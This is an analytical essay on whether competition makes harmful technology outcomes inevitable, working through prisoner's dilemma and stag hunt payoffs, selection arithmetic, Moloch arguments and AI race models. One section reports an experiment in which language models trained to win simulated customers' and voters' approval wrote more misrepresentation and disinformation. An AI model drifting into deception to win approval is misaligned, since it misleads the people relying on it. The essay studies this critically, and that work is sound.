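# "We are our incentives": whether competition makes bad outcomes in technology inevitable, and whether virtue can change them

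## The claim, the opposing claim and the terms they use

"We are our incentives" is a slogan for the view that people who build technology do what competition rewards, so harmful results follow whatever anyone intended. The phrase has no established author. The opposing view is that deliberate ethical choices can change the results, provided enough people make them and others can count on those people. The dispute draws on economics, moral philosophy and game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose).

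In a simple example of the problem, two firms have each finished a version of the same product and can either test it for another six months or ship it now. If both test, customers get a safer product and neither firm loses ground. If only one tests, the other takes the market. If both ship, they share the market as before, but later both have to pay for repairs and lose customers' trust. The people at both firms may well prefer that everyone tested, but both firms still ship.

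### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who explains the two launches by saying "those are the incentives" could mean that rewards predict conduct, so you can forecast what a firm will do if you know what it earns money for. Or they could mean that competition determines the outcome, so an untested product reaches customers whatever the staff of firm A decide. Often they also imply that people who follow their incentives are not to blame. Each of these claims needs its own argument, and it is easy to support one and then talk as if you had supported all three.

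People usually credit the popular form of the claim about prediction to the investor Charlie Munger. Moontower Meta's *The devil's trick* quotes it as "show me the incentives and I'll show you the outcome". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the technology critic Tristan Harris applies the line to social media, predicting that companies that compete for attention will produce shorter attention spans and more extreme content. Munger's longer treatment, *The Psychology of Human Misjudgment*, a talk he rewrote in 2005, is more careful than the line. It describes how Federal Express could not get its night shift to move packages between planes fast enough. Moral appeals failed, but the work got done once the company paid by the shift instead of by the hour and let everyone go home when the planes were loaded. It also describes Xerox salesmen who pushed an inferior machine because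 it carried a better commission. Munger wrote these anecdotes down from memory, but they illustrate the claim. He also thought people could take the idea too far. In his view, the psychologist B. F. Skinner made himself ridiculous by trying to explain everything with rewards.

The Federal Express story suggests that outcomes aren't fixed just because people respond to rewards, since a manager noticed a bad reward and replaced it. Two rival firms have no common manager, so the claim that competition fixes the outcome needs an argument about rivalry itself. One such argument is behind what the blogger Scott Alexander calls a multipolar trap, a competition in which whoever gives up some value gains an edge, until all have given it up. The claim about competition can also hold when the claim about rewards fails. Suppose the engineers at A refuse to ship an untested product, though they lose a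 great deal by refusing, and B ships anyway. Rewards failed to predict what A's engineers would do, but customers still got the untested product.

Munger believed firmly in the power of incentives, but he still blamed people when Westinghouse lost billions of dollars on loans to hotel developers. He put most of the blame on the accountants and senior people who had built the system that made bad loans look profitable. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, in Experimental History's *Incentives are for losers*, and Tal Yarkoni before him also blame the people who respond to the rewards.

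### What counts as an incentive

Ruth Grant, a political theorist at Duke University, says in the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant* that "incentives" entered American discussion in the early 20th century, through Frederick Taylor's scientific management and behaviourist psychology, and that Adam Smith did not use the term. She thinks "to incentivize" is much narrower than "to motivate", which also includes inspiration and curiosity.

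Grant's definition is narrower still. According to a Cato Institute review of her book *Strings Attached*, she defines an incentive as an extra benefit that someone offers on purpose to change a person's choice, and that prompts a particular response. It must be neither the natural result of an action nor deserved pay for it. This definition suits her question of when it is ethical to offer an incentive, but it is too narrow for this report because it leaves out wages and market prices, which the slogan is largely about. In this report, "incentive" in the narrow sense means any external reward or penalty, such as money, market share, rank or legal liability.

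In the broad sense, an incentive is anything that moves a person to act, including conscience. Economists sometimes come close to this usage. For example, an introductory teaching page at Econlib counts cultural norms as incentives.

An engineer at firm A who resigns rather than approve the release is a counterexample to the slogan in the narrow sense of "incentive", because she gave up a salary and got no external reward. In the broad sense she fits the slogan, because her incentive was a clear conscience. But she would also have fit it if she had approved the release, because her incentive would then have been the salary. Since the slogan in that sense fits whatever she does, it cannot be used to predict her choice or to show that the product was bound to ship.

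Philosophers know this problem from psychological egoism, the doctrine that each person ultimately aims only at her own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out that egoism is "trivially true" if self-interest means satisfying any preference one has. It is also useless in that sense, because a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others counts as no less selfish than one who pushes a comrade onto it, since both did what they most wanted. Hauptli's notes on Joel Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism" record a similar reply to a similar argument: it is a tautology that all my motives are mine, and nothing follows from it.

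The broad sense also appears in serious work. In *Works like a Charm*, McDonald cites the economist Gary Becker, who argued in the 1990s that people who do not sign up for welfare benefits value their "personal dignity" above the money. McDonald objects that analysts reconstruct an incentive after the event and then treat it as having been the hidden cause. This seems right about the method but less so about dignity, which might be a real motive. If Becker's claim is that people stay away because applying is humiliating, one could test it by making applying less humiliating and seeing whether more people apply, as long as one names the motive before seeing the result.

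In its narrow sense, the slogan can be tested by removing the external reward and seeing whether the behaviour stops. The psychologist Daniel Batson did roughly this with helping. One hypothesis was that people who feel strong empathy help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Batson let such people believe that nobody would know what they did, and they helped no less. So at least some conduct does not depend on the reward. A weaker doctrine, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, is consistent with this result. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. Kavka's version is a bigger worry for anyone who hopes that firm A will test, because giving up a market for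 the sake of strangers is a large sacrifice that does not benefit friends.

Money also seems to move people less than the slogan implies. Slate Star Codex's *Financial Incentives Are Weaker Than Social Incentives But Very Important Anyway* discusses a *New York Times* article which reports that higher taxes on the rich do not make them work much less and that salary caps do not make athletes play worse. The programmer Kent Beck has a more modest version of the slogan that is probably closer to the truth. In *It's not all about incentives*, he argues that incentives change behaviour at the margin, by tipping people who were undecided. In his example, programmers who are punished for having no tests write useless ones, because writing good tests takes a skill that the punishment does not teach.

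### Two games the firms might be playing

A payoff is a number that measures what a player gets from an outcome. The payoffs below count only narrow incentives and can be thought of as profit. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a pattern of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium is bad if all or nearly all the players prefer some other pattern they could reach together.

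In the prisoner's dilemma the numbers are as follows, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B tests | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ships** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A firm that ships while its rival tests gets 4, the temptation payoff. If both firms test, each gets 3, the reward. If both ship, each gets 1, the punishment. A firm that tests while its rival ships gets 0, the sucker's payoff.

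To find the equilibria, go through the cells and ask whether either firm would want to move.

- Both test: A can go from 3 to 4 by shipping, and so can B. Not an equilibrium.
- A tests, B ships: A can go from 0 to 1 by shipping. Not an equilibrium.
- A ships, B tests: B can go from 0 to 1 by shipping. Not an equilibrium.
- Both ship: a firm that switches to testing alone drops from 1 to 0. Neither moves, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one.

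Shipping is the dominant strategy because a firm gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival ships. Yet both firms would prefer the outcome where both test and get 3 each to the one where both ship and get 1 each.

A firm that ships alone sells to the whole market. If it must then repair all the faulty units, at an extra cost of 2, the temptation falls from 4 to 2, and that one change makes it a different game.

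| | B tests | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A ships** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

- Both test: a firm that ships instead drops from 3 to 2. An equilibrium.
- A tests, B ships: A gains by shipping (0 to 1), and B would gain by testing (2 to 3). Not an equilibrium.
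- A ships, B tests: the same with the firms exchanged. Not an equilibrium.
- Both ship: a firm that tests alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium.

So the stag hunt has two equilibria, one good and one bad. (There is a third if firms may randomise, in which each tests with probability one half, but it is fragile.) A's better choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to test. Let *p* be A's estimate of that probability. Testing pays A 3*p* on average and shipping pays 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so testing is better whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, testing again pays 3*p*, but shipping pays 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. That is higher by 1 for every value of *p*, so a profit-seeking A has no reason to test even if it is certain that B will.

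The claim that competition determines the outcome holds in the prisoner's dilemma if the two firms meet once, cannot sign a binding agreement and care only about profit. It does not hold in the stag hunt, because both firms can follow their incentives and end up in either the good equilibrium or the bad one.

The payoffs in this table are profits. Game theorists often let payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, in which case a firm whose head would hate to ship an untested product would not have a 4 in its table. Players would then pick the dominant strategy almost by definition, and the table would be using the broad sense of "incentive". When the payoffs are only profits, it remains an open question whether real people choose the more profitable row.

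### Virtue, and how it differs from a fine

A virtue is a stable disposition, such as honesty or courage, that still guides conduct when narrow incentives point the other way. The essay *Aligning to Virtues* gives a fair everyday list of virtues to want in politicians: integrity, honor, kindness and dutifulness. The condition about incentives keeps the idea from being empty, since a firm that tests because testing is profitable has shown nothing about whether it is honest. A firm also can't acquire the disposition the week before a launch, because virtue requires cultivation, as Stanford CIS (2020) notes in a discussion of the book *Technology and the Virtues*.

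Virtue-based coordination means reaching and keeping a good outcome because enough participants have virtues that others can recognise and rely on. A regulator can instead change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 2 on any firm that ships without testing lowers the lone shipper's payoff from 4 to 2 and the joint shippers' from 1 to −1. Testing is then dominant, since 3 beats 2 and 0 beats −1, so even firms with no scruples will test. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, as would a contract with damages of that size. Divine Curation's *Note on Mechanism Design* (2021) says that mechanism design, the craft of writing such rules, cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no socially desirable equilibrium. That is strictly correct, since the fine creates a different game, but a regulator with the power to impose the fine can still get firms to test.

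Virtue doesn't change the profits, but if the heads of A and B both keep their word, and each knows this about the other, they can agree to test. Each then gives up the extra 1 it could have gained by cheating. Honesty also matters in the stag hunt, even though a firm there loses nothing by keeping its word if the other does the same. A firm that intends to ship still earns more if its rival tests (2 instead of 1), so it too would promise to test. A promise from a firm whose character nobody knows is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes the same difficulty for two AI laboratories that might each accept a six-month pause. A laboratory that admits it could accept gives its rival an advantage, and it can't know whether the rival's answer is genuine.

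*Foundations of an Expanded Community of Fate* describes some theorists' hope that cleverly designed rights, legal limits and incentives are enough for good government, whatever motives people have. It places Levi and Ugolnik, two scholars who reject this view, in a line of thinkers from Aristotle to Edmund Burke for whom civic virtue is a foundation of good government. They may reject it because rules still depend on people to propose fines, inspect tests and refuse bribes.

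### What the opposing claim has to say

In a more careful version of the case for virtue, most people respond to narrow incentives most of the time, but some keep a commitment even at a real sacrifice, and others can identify them, mainly by what they did when keeping it required sacrifice. Many of the rest are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if enough others do. Learning that a reliable minority will test can make testing the sensible choice for them; in the stag hunt, it only has to raise their estimate of *p* above one half. Once most firms test, ordinary prudence is enough to keep them testing. Defenders of virtue therefore don't need to claim, as they sometimes seem to, that good character simply beats money, which no one could show.

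In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint never becomes the self-interested choice, so somebody must pass up extra profit at every launch. Anyone who argues that virtue can change the outcome has to claim either that enough people will keep doing this or that they can hold out until a law changes the payoffs.

An awkward objection to this is that a clever egoist can imitate virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if I act for long enough as if others mattered to me, they will believe that they do and will cooperate, whether or not it is true. On this account, reputation produces the cooperation, and reputation is a narrow incentive like any other. The defender of virtue can answer that the imitation should fail predictably, when the gain from cheating is very large or when nobody can see it. Six months of testing is such a case if B can see that A has held back its product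 but not whether anyone at A is looking hard for faults.

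## The argument that competition fixes the outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, firms A and B ship untested products because that earns more. Now suppose A's owners don't care about the extra money and test anyway. Anyone who thinks competition fixes the outcome has to explain why the owners' decision makes no difference. The usual explanation is that B will sell more at every launch and A will shrink, until A has so few customers that how it treats them hardly matters.

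Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known version of this argument. Alexander uses the name Moloch, an ancient god whom the poet Allen Ginsberg made an image of modern civilisation, for competition that ruins things without anyone intending it. In the multipolar traps he describes, people compete for customers, votes or territory, and get ahead by giving up something else they value, such as safety, leisure or clean water. Competitors who refuse to give it up lose their places to those who did. Once all the remaining competitors have given it up, none of them has an advantage, and they have lost the thing they gave up.

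Alexander illustrates this with an example about fish farms, which the blog Nintil retells in a reply to him. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects hers saves $300 and loses only $1 to her own waste, so she earns $999 while her neighbours earn $699. The neighbours notice and disconnect theirs too. However many others have disconnected, a farmer earns $299 more by doing the same. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they earned when everyone filtered, but none of them would gain by reconnecting alone.

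The farmers copy one another, but the argument also works without copying. Alexander imagines rats on a crowded island who make art until some of them give it up to spend more time looking for food. Those rats have more young, and after some generations no artists remain, even though the artists never copied the other rats.

### Selection without choice

A market can work like the island. Suppose careless firms, which never test, start with 1% of sales, careful firms have the other 99%, and no firm ever changes type. Because the careless firms spend nothing on testing, their sales grow 10% faster each round. The ratio of careless to careful sales therefore rises by a factor of 1.1 each round, and after *t* rounds it is 1.1ᵗ/99. The careless firms have half the market when 1.1ᵗ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. If their sales grow 30% faster, it takes about 18 rounds.

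| Round | Careless share, growing 10% faster | Careless share, growing 30% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 3% | 19% |
| 24 | 9% | 85% |
| 36 | 24% | 99% |
| 48 | 49% | over 99% |

With the smaller edge, careless firms still have only 9% of the market at round 24, when most people in the industry work for firms that test their products. The good intentions of those firms, which began with 99% of the market, don't slow the careless firms' growth.

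Selection spreads whatever grows faster, so the same arithmetic can favor careful firms. Suppose testing slows a firm's growth as before, but also brings back enough satisfied customers to raise its growth by 15%. Careful firms then grow about 4.5% faster than careless ones (1.15/1.10), and if they started with 1% of the market, they would have half of it after about 103 rounds.

Losing market share is also different from dying out. If careful firms multiply their sales by 1.02 each round and careless ones by 1.122, the careful firms' sales are about 2.6 times their original level at round 48, even though they have lost half the market. On a full island the total population can't grow, so artists who lose share also fall in number.

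Speed matters because people may step in. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that a new law or a scandal ends the advantage of skipping tests. With the smaller advantage, careless firms need 48 rounds, and the advantage has about a 9% chance of lasting that long. With the larger one, they need 18 rounds, and the chance is about 40%.

So the conclusion that care will disappear depends on several conditions:

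- Skipping tests saves more than it loses in customers, staff and lawsuits.
- The advantage lasts for many rounds.
- Careless firms stay careless as they grow, even when they have a reputation to lose.
- Careful firms have to fight for the same customers or the same limited resources, and cannot live on a smaller share.
- Nobody changes the rules for everyone before the careless firms have taken over.

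### What holds the race back

Alexander gives four reasons why most of life doesn't end like the lake. The first is spare resources. Animals that find a whale carcass on the sea floor can feed for a while without fighting over it, and he thinks modern humanity is living off a similar windfall. The second is physical limits, since a slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Third, competition often rewards people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that workers will accept. This protection fails when the profitable choice isn't what people want, for instance if a pesticide that customers don't know about raises the yield but makes them ill. The outcome for firms A and B therefore depends heavily on whether buyers can tell a tested product from an untested one. Fourth, people can coordinate,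 through laws that a state enforces or through customs such as shunning students who cheat.

Alexander doesn't expect these brakes to last. Robots could replace the workers whose wishes employers now have to respect, and the officials who enforce laws compete for jobs and status like everyone else. The only lasting escape he sees is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition.

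Nintil agrees that bad incentives cause many problems but thinks Alexander mistakes textbook assumptions for facts. Under perfect competition, a generous employer goes bankrupt by definition. Real firms have more room to be generous, and competitors sometimes agree to stop competing. PayPal and its rival X.com were exhausting themselves in early 2000 when they agreed to merge, and makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to reduce production as demand fell. But a cartel usually protects its members at their customers' expense.

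The reply also questions whether all of Alexander's examples are traps. A sweatshop owner who doesn't care about his workers' safety is getting what he wants, so the bad conditions come from his preferences, not from a failure to coordinate. If that is right, a more decent owner might run a safer factory, so character would matter.

The sharpest disagreement is over an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others. Nintil answers that somebody would complain at dinner, among relatives who would never kill her, and that the news would spread from one circle to the next until the whole country knew how unpopular the rule was. This seems right about the shocks, because people obey only for fear of what the others will do. In the lake example, however,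 a farmer gains $299 by polluting, whatever she expects her neighbours to do, so learning that they all hate the dirty water doesn't give her a reason to stop.

A little kindness may not be enough there either. The reply suggests that cooperation becomes possible if people are only 95% selfish. Suppose that means each farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of her own. Her filter saves her and each of her 999 neighbours $1, so it is worth about $51 to her, but it costs $300. To keep it running, she would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. Repeated dealings, which the blogger also stresses, look more promising, since farmers who meet every month can retaliate by polluting too or refuse to do business with someone who breaks a pact.

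### From markets to whole societies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe applied a similar argument to whole societies. His theory of "military-economic adaptationism" holds that economic and military competition confines societies and their technologies to a narrow set of paths. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism for the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Constructivists hold that social groups shape technology through their interests and choices. Dafoe thought both views could be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis.

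Dafoe restated the mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. To the old argument against determinism that technology merely opens a door, he replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, because otherwise they would lose their resources to that group.

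The careless firms show how scale can matter in this way. The founders' convictions would correctly explain a single careful firm's testing over ten rounds, even though the result for the whole market over a hundred rounds could be predicted from growth rates alone.

Dafoe's mechanism should also leave much undecided, because it works only on features of a technology that affect wealth or power. Two equally profitable designs can coexist indefinitely, even if one is much better for its users. Dafoe wants people who hope to shape history to know where competition is strong, so that they put their effort where it can have a lasting effect.

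### The future as already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a much bolder claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

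Part of their evidence is parallel invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, considered this the normal pattern in science and thought that discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining.

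They argue that isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

They also explain the obvious exceptions. The United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations, but it had coal, oil and gas to use instead. Governments stopped human cloning, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an edge. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They expect AI that replaces workers to offer such advantages, since a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room she is in, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. In their view, people can therefore choose only whether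 to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago answers them section by section. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys and built long paved roads, yet had no carts. Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody made anything of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. In both cases people had the knowledge, but the technology it made possible either didn't follow or didn't last.

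Carts did eventually reach Mexico, which could be offered as a defense of the claim. Drago replies that a prediction with no time limit can never fail. This is a fair criticism of the sweeping version of the claim, but less fair to the narrower rule about overwhelming advantages. That rule could fail if we estimate the size of a technology's advantage before finding out whether it spread. Barnett and colleagues explain cloning and nuclear power only after the outcomes were known, so those two cases only weakly support the rule.

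Dafoe's point about scale removes some of the disagreement. Mesoamerican societies could do without carts for centuries because they faced no pressure from neighbours who had them, until the Spanish arrived. Drago is right about one region over a long period, but his opponents are closer to right about the world as a whole.

His example of renewable energy bears more directly on what people can do now. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal at first, but governments and investors supported them anyway, and Drago says they now match fossil fuels on cost. The early spending changed which option had the advantage, so nobody had to resist the market forever. In the selection example, this corresponds to moving from a world where carelessness grows faster to one where care does.

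### What an invention's arrival leaves open

Parallel invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Bell, and would have filed them even if Bell had never invented his. But parallel invention is weaker evidence that a society could not have acted otherwise. Hall and Héroult could draw on much the same chemistry and hope for the same profits from cheap aluminium. Two people with the same knowledge and rewards will often do the same thing, but that doesn't show what they would have done under different rewards. Historians can also count only the inventions that somebody made, because those that everyone passed over left no patents to compare.

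Even if a technology is bound to arrive, people may be able to change when it does. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible, and the choice they pose between hastening automation and waiting makes sense only if people can affect the date. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 in 2022, but they estimate that enough computing power to do so first became available around 2020. Drago points to decisions that made such models arrive sooner: Google published the design they use when it could have made more money by keeping it secret, and donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI without expecting a return.

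Inventors have more freedom over the design of some technologies than others. Hall and Héroult seem to have had very little because of the chemistry, but writing developed on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, as Barnett and colleagues themselves note. People have even more freedom over how they use a technology. The United States kept its nuclear weapons but almost stopped building nuclear power stations, though both rest on the same physics.

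Firms A and B's product may well reach customers whatever either firm does, because a third firm would launch it if both held back. But that doesn't mean it has to arrive untested. Getting from "someone will build it" to "someone will build it badly" requires the selection argument and all its conditions, which parallel invention doesn't supply. The essay *Human agency at stake* makes a similar distinction, accepting that automation is inevitable but denying that this is what limits human agency.

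Kulveit objects to the Mechanize essay on different grounds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but he sees a trend towards one and says an "intentional civilization" could choose its own path through the possible technologies. Dafoe's mechanism would then stop working, since it depends on competition between separate groups. Alexander hopes for much the same thing but worries about outsiders, because a community that agrees to restrain itself still has to compete with everyone who didn't agree. The agreement therefore has to include all the competitors.

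### Language models that compete for approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested part of the argument on language models. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronic product from Amazon and wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers, each with a different biography, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers chose, and discarded the other. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The election task used candidates' biographies and simulated voters, and the social media task used news articles and simulated users.

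They did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told both to stay truthful. Then they had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new examples per task, and used GPT-4o to check for deception and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Harm | Messages with the harm, before | After |
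|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged unsafe behaviour more on social media. Llama was the exception on social media, where it became more popular and more accurate.

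The abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also combines results from different model versions in its sales and election figures. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the Llama model that El and Zou trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise in misrepresentation reported with that gain comes from the Llama model trained with text feedback.

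The experiment is some evidence that standards can slip without anyone wanting them to, since nobody asked for false claims. But deception seems to have contributed little to the winning in the sales task. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if each of those had won every vote instead of half, they would account for 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. In Alexander's argument the advantage comes from the sacrifice, but most of the advantage here came from something else. So if GPT-4o caught most of the false pitches, a seller could probably screen them out and keep most of the extra sales.

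Simulated customers may also differ from real ones. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result in the simulation. This shows that the pitches appeal to people, but not that people reward false ones. When El and Zou replaced the simulated customers' biographies with profiles of age, sex, education and income, the trained models won again. On average, misrepresentation and populism rose again, election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

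El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return it or warn anyone else. This makes the selection argument's first condition, that carelessness saves more than it loses, much easier to meet than in an actual shop. No firm grew or went bankrupt in the simulation, so it can't show whether careless sellers would replace careful ones.

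El and Zou did meet one obstacle when they tried to train GPT-4o mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media, and OpenAI's rule does not apply to models such as Qwen and Llama, which people can download and train themselves.

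## Which game a technology race is

Good intentions are much less likely to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side must give up a gain to cooperate even if it trusts the other completely, than in a stag hunt, where trust is enough. People who say "if we don't build it, someone else will" usually assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Many analysts assume that countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are in a prisoner's dilemma. AGI means AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts by modelling the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who like Root wrote for the research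 organisation RAND, name the game in their title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### A prize that may destroy the winner

A philosophy teacher disputes this in the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and both get 0. If the side that builds it first keeps control, it takes *W* from the other side, which gets −*W*. With probability *q*, the first side loses control of its system, and both sides suffer a disaster worth *D*, a large negative number. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

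A's average payoffs are therefore:

- Both pause: 0.
- A builds alone: (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*.
- A pauses alone: −(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*.
- Both build: *qD*, because A's equal chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out.

If B builds, A gets *qD* by building too, which is (1 − *q*)*W* more than it gets by pausing. If B pauses, A gains by building only when (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* is above 0, that is, when *q* is below *W*/(*W* − *D*). Below that threshold, each side does better by building whatever the other does, even though both prefer the 0 they get if both pause to the *qD* they get if both build, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, A does better by pausing if B pauses, and the game is a stag hunt.

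If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good (*W* = 1 and *D* = −9), the threshold is 10%.

| | A's payoff at *q* = 0.05 | A's payoff at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| A pauses alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk, A gains 0.50 by building while B pauses. At 20%, A loses 1.00 by doing the same, so A would rather pause as long as B does.

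The threshold depends only on how large the disaster is compared with the prize. If the two are equal, it is 50%, and if the disaster is 99 times larger, it is 1%. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". In this model, that figure is far too high for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than victory is good. One reader objected that the prize could be enormous too, since a leader who expects to die of old age might hope superintelligence would let him live more or less forever. With *W* = 3 and *D* = −9, the threshold rises to 25%.

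These payoffs cover whatever the players care about, not just the profits in the first section. A company head who worries only about losing the company might put the disaster at −4, which gives a threshold of 20%. Another who also counts the deaths of strangers might put it at −9. If both think the risk is 15%, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second in a stag hunt. So concern for other people can remove the temptation to build while the other side pauses, not just make someone accept a worse payoff.

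### How much trust a pause needs

Even in the stag hunt, A should pause only if it thinks B is likely enough to pause. Let *p* be A's estimate of that probability. Whatever B does, building instead of pausing improves A's position in the contest by (1 − *q*)*W* on average. It also adds a danger worth *qD*, but only if B pauses, because if B builds the danger is there already. Pausing is therefore better when *p* × (−*qD*) is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or

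*p* > (1 − *q*)*W* / (−*qD*).

With *W* = 1 and *D* = −9, this gives 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, when the risk is 20%. When the risk is 15%, it gives 0.85/1.35, or about 63%, and when the risk is 10%, A would have to be certain.

A stag hunt can therefore still end badly. Suppose two governments each put the risk at 15% and the chance that the other will pause at 60%. Each would need that chance to be 63% before pausing, so both build, and each gets an average payoff of −1.35 instead of 0. Neither was greedy in the sense that the prisoner's dilemma requires, since each would have paused if it had been sure the other would too.

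The post also points out that fear of losing cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because A's payoff from building against a rival that has paused doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. But fear of losing does raise the trust that A needs. If A would lose 5 instead of 1 from being dominated by the rival, the required probability at a 20% risk rises from 44% to about 71%. Countries that regard each other as enemies may therefore agree that racing is mad and still need far more assurance than two friendly companies would.

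### Whether a second builder adds danger

People at AI companies openly say they are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts this but argues that it doesn't show racing is in their interest, even their selfish interest. She imagines champions furiously playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which is a mistake if they want a prize. She also imagines several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that a neighbour will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

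Grace argues against two inferences that people draw from the word "race": that a developer must move fast even at great risk to others, and that trying to persuade rivals to slow down is pointless because they are bound to want to win. Both inferences depend on racing being in a developer's interest, and the fact that developers race doesn't establish that. It is some evidence that they believe it, though, and a rival who believes it wrongly will still race.

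The Trojan horse also differs from the model because the Greeks inside it sacked only the city that let them in. If AI disasters were like that, a city should leave its horse outside even if all its neighbours took theirs in. In the model, the disaster reaches everyone, so A's restraint protects nobody once B has decided to build. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first, waiting has no value as a hedge. That is right if the rival will build anyway, but if the rival might pause, waiting keeps open the possibility that nobody builds.

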